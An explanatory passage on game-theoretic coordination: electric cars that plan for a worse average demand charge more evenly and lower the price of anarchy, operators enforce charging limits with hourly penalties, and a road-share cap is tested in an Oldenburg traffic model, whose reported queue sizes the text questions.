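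Electric cars that plan cautiously can reach the lowest total bill without any added fee. In *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (2026), each car can draw up to 2 kW between 5 pm and 10 am and plans for an average demand that may differ from the expected one. As the allowance for error grows from zero, which gives the Wardrop equilibrium, to 1.2, the price of anarchy falls to 1.

The two-period example suggests why. If a car prepares for the worst average within a distance ε of the one it expects, its worst-case bill includes an extra term equal to ε times the length of its charging plan as a vector. This term is smallest when the car spreads its charging evenly. At ε ≈ 1.46, cars that treat the average as fixed choose 0.75 and 1.25. A larger ε makes them spread their charging too evenly.

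Operators can also enforce limits with a price. In a simulation by Paccagnan and colleagues, 100 cars with different needs and plug-in times shared a limit of 0.55 kW per car, which was binding in the middle of the night. A coordinator announced a penalty for each hour and raised it while the cars exceeded the limit. In the two-period example, a limit of 1.4 units at night leads to a penalty of 0.2, which makes the two periods equally expensive again.

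The same paper tests a limit on the share of drivers using one road in a model of Oldenburg, Germany, with 213 roads and 60 drivers. Without the limit, 10 per cent of the drivers used the road and queued for 7.28 minutes. With a limit of 3 per cent, the queue fell to 1.42 minutes, but queues on the alternative route grew visibly longer. Paccagnan and colleagues give no total travel time, so the drivers as a whole may have gained or lost.

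The size of these queues is also doubtful. With the stated settings, a road can pass one car every four seconds, or about 1,800 in a two-hour rush, so 60 drivers would not cause a queue.
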